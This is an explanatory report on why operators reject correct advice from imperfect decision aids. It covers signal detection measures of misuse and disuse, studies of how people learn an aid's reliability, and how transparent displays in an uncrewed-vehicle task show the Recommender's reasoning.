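# How showing a decision aid's reasons can reduce the rejection of its correct advice

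## Decision aids and the four outcomes of advice

A decision aid is a system that recommends a choice, which a person can accept or reject. Operators use such aids in defence, finance, healthcare and aviation, but the aids are sometimes wrong. Human factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, worry that as a result people follow bad advice and reject good advice. To make operators less likely to reject good advice, some of these psychologists have proposed displaying the reasons for a recommendation alongside it.

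Suppose an operator has to send one of two uncrewed vehicles to search a stretch of coast. The vehicles differ in how soon they would arrive, how easily a third party could spot them and how much fuel they would burn. Each factor counts for a set percentage of the decision, and rain or other conditions along a vehicle's path can raise or lower its scores. A program called the Recommender uses the same figures to recommend one vehicle, which it labels Plan A. The other is Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to choose. The Recommender has been wrong about one time in four so far, and the label "Plan A" doesn't show whether it is wrong this time.

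In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 such missions. The experimenters warned them in training that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable", and after each mission the participants learned whether its advice and their own choice had been correct. The Recommender erred by missing a relevant condition or miscalculating its effect, so a participant could in principle catch the error by redoing the sums. This was easy when one feature carried 80 per cent of the weight and harder when two features carried 45 per cent each.

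### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of an aid's recommendations that are correct over many cases. The Recommender's was 75 per cent. This figure is the same for every recommendation, so it cannot help an operator tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. An operator who knew nothing else would do best to accept them all, since Plan A is right three times as often as Plan B. To do better, the operator needs information about the specific mission.

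*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applies research on trust between people to machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour, which in the vehicle task means choosing Plan A. In their account, a person's beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

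People's reliance on a system often does not match their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. Because trust guides reliance without fully determining it, an experimenter has to measure the two separately. A participant may well accept advice she distrusts because her 25 seconds are running out. Choices of Plan A are easy to count, but measuring trust takes a questionnaire.

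### Misuse and disuse

A recommendation is correct or incorrect, and the operator accepts it or rejects it. The table gives the four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is incorrect** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

The terms hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains them using a signal that is present or absent. For advice, a correct recommendation takes the place of a present signal. A false alarm therefore means that the operator accepted incorrect advice, whether or not the aid sounded an alarm.

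When there are only two plans, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right plan. With five plans, an operator could reject one bad plan and choose another. The table therefore describes how well people handle advice, which is the same as how well they decide only in tasks with two options.

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" go back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who used them more broadly. They defined "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off, "misuse" as overreliance on automation, and "disuse" as its neglect or underutilization. An operator who leaves a system switched off all day is therefore disusing it, even though it never recommended anything. Lee and See's examples are similarly broad. They cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers as a case of disuse, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty as a case of misuse. The crew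 failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. A book chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), also treats both failures as wrong choices between automation and a manual or less advanced means of control.

Recent experiments on decision aids define misuse and disuse more narrowly, in terms of individual recommendations. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, misuse means accepting an incorrect recommendation and disuse means rejecting a correct one. This report uses both words in these senses from here on.

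The choice of definition can change how an aid is judged. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, for about three quarters of a second each, and judged whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, the students saw the answer from a program called the contrast detector before giving their own. They erred on 27 per cent of the slides that the program got wrong and on 13 per cent of those it got right, so misuse was about twice as common as disuse.

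In other studies with the same kind of slides, students answered before they saw the program's verdict. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the program's on ten random slides. Even among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this reversal to the order of events, because people who see a verdict first can rely on it instead of searching for themselves. They may be right, but the experimenters also changed the measure from single answers to one choice about a whole batch, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

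### Telling good advice from bad

Two proportions summarise an operator's session. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, so the disuse rate is 1 − H. The misuse rate, F, is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator accepts, so the correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

The hit rate, H, is a poor measure of judgement on its own. Someone who accepts every recommendation has an H of 1 and no disuse, but also an F of 1. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is how well the operator tells correct from incorrect advice. Response bias (c) is the operator's general tendency to agree or disagree.

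The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. This impression is stronger on average when the advice is correct, but it varies, so some incorrect recommendations seem sounder than some correct ones. The operator accepts a recommendation when the impression is stronger than a cut-off. Suppose the impressions from correct and incorrect advice follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for incorrect advice lower on the scale. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint. When the cut-off is low, the operator accepts most advice and c is negative.

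Nobody can observe these curves directly, but H and F are enough to place them. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the peaks at d′/2 and −d′/2 and the cut-off at c. The share of correct advice that clears the cut-off is H, which gives z(H) = d′/2 − c. The share of incorrect advice that clears it is F, which gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. Hence:

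d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Perception researchers use the same two formulas. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, for example, H is the share of stimulus trials on which the participant reported a stimulus.

Suppose an operator accepts 70 per cent of the correct recommendations and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. Then H = 0.70 and F = 0.40, so z(H) is about 0.524 and z(F) about −0.253, which gives a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about −0.14. This operator can tell good advice from bad to some extent and leans slightly towards agreement.

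A more agreeable colleague might have H = 0.80 and F = 0.53. This colleague's d′ is about 0.77, practically the same as the less agreeable colleague's, while c is about −0.46. Disuse falls from 30 to 20 per cent, which an experimenter who looked only at hit rates would record as an improvement. But misuse rises from 40 to 53 per cent, and the colleague is no better at spotting which advice to refuse.

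The effect of these rates depends on the aid's reliability. Over 200 missions with a 75 per cent reliable aid, the first operator receives 150 correct recommendations and rejects 45 of them. The operator also rejects 30 of the 50 incorrect ones, and so makes 135 right decisions. Accepting every recommendation would give 150. With the same H and F, the operator's own judgement does better than accepting everything only if the aid's reliability is below two thirds. Poor scrutiny of a fairly good aid can therefore do harm, and some tendency to agree is not a fault in an operator whose aid is usually right.

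Real operators can do worse than the one in the worked case. In an experiment from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid named Caskade recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants accepted its advice 75.3 per cent of the time when it was correct and 56.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They were not following it blindly, though an earlier experiment in the same work found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about −0.43 for these two averages. These values are rough, partly because they come from group averages rather than each participant's own rates, and partly because Caskade was wrong on only eight trials.

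When an aid makes few errors, the estimate of F is imprecise. In the vehicle task, each block of 100 missions contained 25 incorrect recommendations, so accepting one of them raised a participant's F by four percentage points. A participant who accepted none of the 25 would have an F of 0, for which z is infinite. The experimenters therefore replaced any rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind, and any rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n. An F of 0 thus became 0.02.

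Experimenters also differ in how they define a hit. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) ran a vehicle task with aids of 65 and 90 per cent reliability. Participants judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate and decided whether to take its advice. They scored a hit only if they accepted correct advice and also judged the information correctly. On this stricter count, 1 − H can exceed the rate at which people rejected correct advice, because it includes cases where they accepted the advice but misjudged the information.

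Their experiment is directly relevant to transparency, which means showing the reasons behind a recommendation and the outcomes the aid predicts. Proponents claim that seeing the reasons lets an operator judge each recommendation on the evidence in the present case as well as on the aid's record. If so, operators who can see the reasons should reject less of an unreliable aid's correct advice than operators who see few or none of them.

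## Why operators reject correct advice from an aid with a poor record

An operator who doesn't know how reliable an aid is has to estimate it from the successes and failures she has seen. Operators accept less advice from an aid they think is unreliable, and some of the advice they reject is correct. Rejecting it can be a mistake, but an operator who is good at the task will reject some correct advice even when she uses the aid as well as possible.

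### How people learn an aid's reliability

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments led by Jack Hutchinson with students at the University of Western Australia. The students classified vessels on a map as one of six types and rated their confidence. A program then recommended a classification, which they accepted or rejected, and they learned the right answer. After each vessel, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the program's next classification was to be correct.

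In one of the experiments, the program was right on 90 per cent of the first 40 vessels for one group and 60 per cent for another. For the remaining 80 vessels, it was right 75 per cent of the time in both groups. Nobody told the students about the change. Across the three experiments, average estimates of the program's reliability moved slowly towards the true figure but did not fully reach it. They also depended heavily on whether the latest recommendation had been correct.

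Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to the estimates of 240 students. One of them, the delta rule, is a standard account of learning in which a person corrects an estimate by a fixed fraction of its latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.75 and α is 0.03, a wrong recommendation lowers the estimate to about 0.73.

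A variant with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. A person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. In the group that began with the 60 per cent program, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38 and the average threshold was 0.35. Suppose both estimates stand at 0.75 and the program errs. They fall to 0.73 and 0.47, and because the gap is below the threshold, the person reports 0.73. After a second error the estimates are 0.71 and 0.29, and the person reports 0.29. One correct recommendation then narrows the gap enough that the person reports 0.71 again. Two errors in a row can thus briefly cut a person's reported estimate of an aid by more than half, even if the aid's long-run record has hardly changed.

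Because people update their estimate of the program's accuracy slowly, it also lags behind when the accuracy changes. At a rate of 0.03, a person's estimate from before the last 40 recommendations still has about 30 per cent of the weight. If someone had correctly estimated the accuracy at 60 per cent and it then rose to 75 per cent, their estimate after 40 more vessels would be about 71 per cent on average.

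The best model varied a good deal between students. For 83 per cent of them, one model was clearly better than the others. Among these students, a model with no learning was best for 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition. A model in which people weigh all past cases equally, as they should if reliability never changes, was best for no more than 9 per cent in any condition.

Giving recent cases more weight makes sense when an aid's reliability may have changed, for instance because of bad weather or a cyberattack. In this task, though, it misled the students. Each set of eight vessels at 75 per cent reliability contained exactly six correct recommendations, so if the program got the first one wrong, six of the remaining seven would be right. An error therefore made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be correct, but the students lowered their estimates.

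Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) describe the other two experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. In one, reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels for two of the groups. In the other, it began at 90 per cent, dropped to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for 40 vessels, and then returned to 90. A period of low reliability lowered people's later estimates of the aid's reliability, even after it was highly reliable again. An aid can therefore keep a poor reputation after it improves, and an operator who relies on that reputation will reject advice that is now usually correct.

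Small changes in an aid's reliability are hard to detect. A fall from 75 to 70 per cent adds an average of five errors per hundred recommendations, but chance alone makes the number of errors vary by four or five. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* studies unannounced losses of this size, using reports from 60 participants over 100 trials. Some errors are also more noticeable than others. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines this factor and the length of people's exposure to a system.

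Keeping track of several aids is harder still. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes with help from aids of different reliability. Reliability affected the students' performance more when an 82 per cent reliable aid and a 50 per cent reliable aid appeared in separate sessions than when the experimenters mixed aids of different reliability at random. In the mixed version, performance depended more on whether the current suggestion was right.

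### Failures, successes and the expectation of perfection

Trust falls further after an error than it rises after a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured both changes in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they answered from memory, saw an aid's recommendation, answered again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

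Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct one, so it took about three correct recommendations to restore the trust lost after one wrong one. By the last trial, average trust was 57 with the 70 per cent aid, 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid.

This asymmetry need not be a bias against the aid, because an unbiased learner whose aid is usually right would also be expected to react more to its failures than to its successes. Under the delta rule, someone who estimates that an aid is right 75 per cent of the time changes that estimate three times as much after an error as after a success, because the error is three times as far from what she expected. The comparison is loose, since trust and estimated reliability are different things.

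Other changes in trust in the same experiment are harder to justify. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they had followed it and by 3.7 if they had kept their own answer, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong first answer, but by only 1.2 when participants had already been right. An operator who is good at the task may therefore give an aid less credit for correct advice simply because she rarely needs it.

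Some researchers attribute people's underestimation of decision aids to a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly. On this account, errors stand out to people who expect none, so they give those errors too much weight. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that people often underestimate imperfect aids and suggest the schema as a possible reason.

Two of the experiments they review give somewhat conflicting evidence about the schema. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, although it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. Participants who were told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 per cent estimated it more accurately. If high expectations led to harsh judgements, the group told 90 per cent should have judged the aid most harshly. It seems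 more likely that their high starting point offset a general tendency to guess low. Pop and colleagues used a simulated X-ray task in which an aid's reliability fell from 100 to 80 per cent, rose from 60 to 80 per cent, or stayed at 80. Participants with high expectations of automation adjusted their estimates more when the aid's performance changed, which fits the schema better.

The way experimenters ask for estimates may also cause part of the underestimation. In Hutchinson's experiments, the slider returned to 50 per cent before each answer. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that this could have anchored the answers, and an anchor at 50 would lower estimates for a program that is 75 per cent accurate. They still favoured the model with two learning rates after repeating their analysis with a correction for systematic distortions of this kind, but that analysis did not measure how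 much the slider lowered the estimates.

Trust does not always follow an aid's performance. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 online participants whether images contained more orange or more blue. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Although participants learned the right answer after each trial, their trust did not change as the aid got better or worse. The group that began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout.

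Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that participants kept relying on it. But accuracy is a weak measure of reliance, because a person who accepts a fixed share of an aid's advice will also do better as the aid improves. An earlier experiment without feedback, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), measured reliance directly by counting how often people switched to the aid's answer after first giving a different one. Switching tended to rise when reliability rose and to fall when it fell, while trust again stayed level. The two switching trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant on its own.

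These results make it risky to attribute disuse to low trust alone. Yang and colleagues asked about trust after every trial and Holland and Neyedli only after every tenth, which may be why only Yang and colleagues found that trust changed.

### The 70 per cent threshold

If an aid is bad enough, a person might do better without it. Human factors researchers often put the dividing line at a reliability of about 70 per cent, a figure from Wickens and Dixon (2007). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon reached that figure. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with scores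 of 2 or −2 for a few more extreme cases. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, which crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid helped or harmed and don't depend on whether a study was large enough to reach significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, using similar tasks, and without those studies there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

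The individual results vary widely too. In one study, a 67 per cent reliable aid greatly improved performance on an artificial visual search task, while in another, a 60 per cent reliable aid greatly harmed performance in simulated flight. Rein and colleagues suggest that the effect of reliability may depend on the task, the people and how many other things they have to do. It should also depend on how well people perform without the aid. A 65 per cent reliable aid can help someone who would otherwise be guessing much more than it can help an expert.

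Even with a firm threshold, the operator of a 65 per cent reliable aid, such as the weaker one in the experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, would still have to decide how to treat each recommendation. The threshold comes from comparing people who have an aid with people who don't, and some of those with a poor aid may have done badly because they followed it too readily. Zhang and colleagues note that people often rely on flawed automation to save effort for other tasks.

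### When rejecting correct advice is a mistake

Suppose a 65 per cent reliable aid recommends one of two options, and the operator has no other evidence about which is better. If she accepts every recommendation, she is right 65 per cent of the time. She may feel that such an aid deserves to be overruled now and then, and accept only 65 per cent of its advice. Psychologists call this probability matching. Because she has no idea which recommendations are wrong, she accepts 65 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 35 per cent of the incorrect ones. Her accuracy is:

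0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545

The operator is right 54.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and rejects 35 per cent of the aid's correct advice. If she accepts a share a of the advice at random, her accuracy is 0.35 + 0.30a, so she would do best by accepting all of it. Each ten-point drop in acceptance lowers her accuracy by three points.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which operators matched probabilities when they could not see the raw data behind an aid's verdict. Their disuse of the aid was irrational in the sense that they could have done better with the information they had.

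Now suppose the operator can examine the case herself and is right 80 per cent of the time without the aid. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the aid's, so that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Out of 100 recommendations, she can expect the following:

| | Aid correct | Aid incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's own answer right** | 52 | 28 |
| **Operator's own answer wrong** | 13 | 7 |

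The operator and the aid disagree in 41 of 100 cases. She is right in 28 of those and the aid in 13, so she should side with herself whenever they disagree. This keeps her accuracy at 80 per cent, but it also means she rejects 13 of the aid's 65 correct recommendations, a disuse rate of 20 per cent. Accepting every recommendation would reduce that rate to zero but lower her accuracy to 65 per cent.

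With only two options, an operator does better by siding with the more accurate party, herself or the aid, in every disagreement than by always siding with the less accurate one, even if their errors are not independent. Independence affects only how often she rejects correct advice. If she and the aid tended to be right on the same cases, she would reject less than a fifth of its correct advice.

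The operator could do better still if she knew when to doubt herself. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of the cases and guesses on the rest, which again makes 80 per cent overall. If she can tell which cases she is guessing on, and the aid is still right 65 per cent of the time on those, she should accept its advice there and trust herself on the rest. Her accuracy rises to about 84 per cent, and her disuse falls from 20 to 7.5 per cent. Some of the disuse in the earlier case was therefore unavoidable only because she treated all her answers as equally good.

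The word "disuse" can obscure this distinction because researchers define it differently. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 2003 definition by Dzindolet and others, in which disuse means distrusting an aid that is more accurate than oneself. By that definition, the operator who is right 80 per cent of the time isn't disusing an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time. By the narrower definition that recent experimenters use, she disuses it 13 times in 100, and is right to do so given what she knows.

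There is some evidence that people follow roughly the right rule. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted more advice when they thought the program was more reliable than their own classifications. But people can apply this rule to wrong estimates of reliability. If an operator is right 70 per cent of the time and her aid 75 per cent, she should defer to it when they disagree. If she thinks the aid is right only 65 per cent of the time, she will keep her own answer instead and, if their errors are independent, reject 30 per cent of the aid's correct advice. Overconfidence in her own answers would have the same effect. Wrong estimates cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Hutchinson and colleagues also found that estimates of reliability and acceptance rates diverged after a period of low reliability.

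### Weak aids and strong aids

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), Bartlett and McCarley tested how much people lose by giving an aid too little weight. Participants made two-way judgements alone or with an aid that was 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved their ability to tell the alternatives apart. Yet participants came close to the best possible use of the 60 per cent aid and fell far short of it with the other two. Bartlett and McCarley call this ironic because the more reliable aids had the most to offer.

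The reason lies in how much there is to gain. Treat the operator and the aid as two independent judges, each with its own sensitivity, and suppose that the aid reports how strong its evidence is. The best way to combine them is to weight each judge's evidence by its sensitivity. The sensitivity of the pair is then:

d′(pair) = √[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²]

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias is right about 77 per cent of the time. An unbiased aid that is 60 per cent reliable has a d′ of only about 0.5, so combining its evidence perfectly with hers would give a d′ of 1.58 and raise her accuracy by about one percentage point. She would therefore lose only that one point by ignoring the aid. An 85 per cent reliable aid could raise her accuracy to 90 per cent and a 96 per cent reliable aid to about 97 per cent, so ignoring them would lose her 13 and 20 points respectively. She would gain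 somewhat less from an aid that gave only a verdict, without the strength of its evidence.

Most people make some use of strong aids. In their 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with a 93 per cent reliable aid to help them. They compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. In one of these models, the person settles every disagreement with the aid at random. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time on her own would reach 86.5 per cent this way, but 93 per cent if she always deferred to the aid. Participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar result with an aid whose sensitivity (d′) was 3, and that pairs of people worked together far more efficiently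 than people and the aid did.

Operators may reject correct advice because they adjust to an aid's verdict in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose that the two options are equally likely beforehand and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An operator should then overrule an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time if her own evidence favours the other option by more than about 1.9 to 1. The threshold rises to about 5.7 to 1 for an 85 per cent aid and 24 to 1 for a 96 per cent aid. Someone who overrules every aid at odds of 3 to 1 would be a little too deferential to the weakest of these and much too dismissive of the strongest. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested this account, which earlier research had suggested. Bartlett and McCarley had cautioned that other ways of combining judgements, including the coin toss, would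 produce much the same pattern in the data.

Operators can also look for more evidence before they decide. In a meta-analysis of studies of automated alarms, Schuler found that people more often acted on an alarm without checking it when a larger share of the alarms were genuine, and more often checked it against other information when the automation performed worse. But checking takes time. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who had to look for threats in images while doing a tracking task accepted some loss of accuracy on the images to give the tracking more attention. An operator in that position may have good reason to skip the check that would have shown her the advice was correct.

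## What a transparent display shows

Human factors psychologists call a display transparent if it lets an operator see how a decision aid arrived at its advice. Earlier writers called this quality visibility or observability. An operator who can see how the aid arrived at its advice can check it faster than one who has to work out the answer from scratch.

Transparency applies to more than advice. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which tested transparency in a nuclear power plant simulator, describes it as a long-held design principle. Under this principle, an operator should be able to see a system's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly in its interface. A panel that shows which valve a controller has just opened would be transparent in this sense, though it recommends nothing. A systematic review, *Agent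 Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found only six studies, 35 per cent of its total, in which participants responded to an aid's proposals. For a decision aid, transparency concerns only the aid's reasons and predicted outcomes.

### Four meanings of transparency

In research on advice, experimenters use "transparency" to mean four things. Raw data are the figures the aid works from. Reasons show how the aid got from those figures to a particular recommendation. A confidence rating is the aid's estimate of how likely that recommendation is to be correct. General instruction explains how the aid works in every case, and operators usually receive it before they start.

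Raw data can expose some errors but not others. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked participants to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using a program that forecast the snowfall with or without showing the data behind its forecast. In the first of two experiments, forecasts went wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the data agreed with the forecast even when it was wrong. In the second, the program miscalculated, and the data could disagree with its forecast. Only in the second could participants have caught an error by comparing the two. Reasons are limited in the same way, because they can expose a mistake in an aid's working but can't show that a sound calculation will turn out to be wrong.

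Someone who sees only the raw data must work out what they imply. If she also sees the aid's reasons, she can tell how it interpreted the data and look for where that interpretation doesn't fit them. In the vehicle task, every participant sees the raw data on the map, and the experimenters vary only how much of the Recommender's reasoning appears beside the data.

A confidence rating doesn't show the operator which part of the advice to check. If the Recommender's rating for Plan A is only "somewhat confident", she knows to be careful, but not whether the problem is in the travel times or the fuel. *Transparent systems, opaque results* nevertheless treats such ratings as a form of transparency. In its second experiment, half the participants saw them beside the advice of Caskade, the aid that recommended turning a ship left or right.

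In its first experiment, 72 students received general instruction before they began. They learned that Caskade considered three things: how far apart the ships would pass, how little the manoeuvre would delay the voyage, and whether it obeyed the collision regulations. They did not learn the formula, which gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each count and added the three. Caskade recommended the turn with the smaller total. A student who knew about the regulations could expect Caskade to favour right turns, which the regulations prefer. But the instruction was the same for all 40 scenarios, so it could not show her that Caskade had got a particular one wrong.

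*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and others, which found that transparency had a large average benefit for accuracy. The meta-analysis pooled studies of raw data, confidence ratings and instruction on algorithms, so a designer can't tell from the average alone which of these to display.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Designers of transparent displays often work from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They had in mind agents that plan and act with some independence, such as military robots, but the model applies equally well to an aid that only recommends.

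Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. A map might show the agent's intended route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, each vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can reach the target sooner and more opaque if it has the right equipment. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the closest vehicle. Level 3 covers the outcomes the agent projects, including how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the projection is.

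The levels come from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, grasps what they mean together and then projects what will happen next. In that theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before it, but the levels of transparency do not have to. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning.

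They also expect a transparent display to lower the operator's trust in an aid if it shows that the aid is unreliable. They expect workload to rise with transparency because the operator has more to read, unless the display saves her some work, for instance by doing calculations she would otherwise do in her head.

The model counts a confidence rating as part of transparency because Level 3 includes the likelihood of error. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* acknowledges the overlap but treats confidence ratings separately from transparency, on the grounds that a rating expresses statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into how the aid works. Separating them helps show whether reasons in particular reduce disuse, since ratings and reasons affect operators differently.

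### The vehicle task step by step

Researchers at the University of Western Australia used the SAT model and advice from Australian defence scientists to design the displays for their vehicle task. Each mission presents an aerial map of a rural, coastal or urban area. The map shows the area to search and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. A line from each vehicle marks its route. Each vehicle has scores for three capabilities (travel time, discoverability and fuel use), and lower scores are better. A separate window shows the percentage weight of each capability.

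Four yellow symbols on the map stand for environmental factors, such as rain or a thunderstorm. A factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route, and in most missions one to three of the four do. Each symbol has a letter beside it for the capability the factor affects (T for time, D for discoverability, F for fuel), along with a plus or minus sign and an amount. A list of alerts repeats this information in words.

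To find the right vehicle, a participant first corrects the scores for any factors on the routes. She then compares the vehicles on each capability and takes the weights into account. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, only the first capability matters. With 45, 45 and 10, she has to look at two, because a vehicle that is better on any two leads on capabilities that carry at least 55 per cent of the weight.

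The Recommender makes the same calculation, sometimes wrongly, to arrive at its Plan A. Participants first complete 20 practice missions without it, so they know how to do the calculation themselves.

### Low, medium and high transparency

The low transparency display contains a small table with a row for each capability, and capabilities with heavier weights have taller rows. The experimenters fix the weights in advance and also show them as percentages, so the table adds little to what participants can already see, and the display is close to a bare recommendation.

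For each capability, the high transparency display labels one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" and shows a bar graph, with Plan A always on the left. Each bar contains the Recommender's score for that vehicle. A shorter bar means a better vehicle, and a green border marks the one the Recommender rates better. If the Recommender has taken a factor into account, the factor's symbol appears above the bar with the amount the Recommender added or subtracted.

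*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used an earlier version of the task and compared high transparency with medium transparency. The medium display shows the labels and final scores, but not the factors behind them. The experimenters left out low transparency because it consistently produced poor results in earlier studies.

| What the participant can see | Low | Medium | High |
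|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each capability, as row height | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each capability | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Recommender's final scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| The factors it counted and the amount it gave each | No | No | Yes |

If participants do better with high than with low transparency, the cause could therefore be the labels, the final scores or the working behind them. Comparing high with medium transparency comes closer to testing the working alone. The experiments also had different time limits. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each mission in the experiment with the medium display and 25 in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

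The experimenters describe low transparency as roughly equal to SAT Level 1, medium as Levels 1 and 2, and high as all three. The high display reaches Level 3 because it projects how each factor will change a vehicle's scores, but it doesn't give the likelihood of success or error, which Chen and colleagues also include in that level.

All these displays accompany a recommendation, but they might help simply by giving people a clearer picture of the mission. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. Each participant received either none, a medium amount or a high amount of it, and completed missions under both conditions. More information led to significantly better choices of vehicle only when participants also had a recommendation, so a clearer picture of the mission was apparently not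 enough by itself.

### How an error appears

Suppose travel time carries 80 per cent of the weight. Without rain, vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 24. A rain symbol on vehicle 1's route, marked T +6, raises its time to 26 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender does not account for the rain, compares 20 with 24 and recommends vehicle 1 as Plan A.

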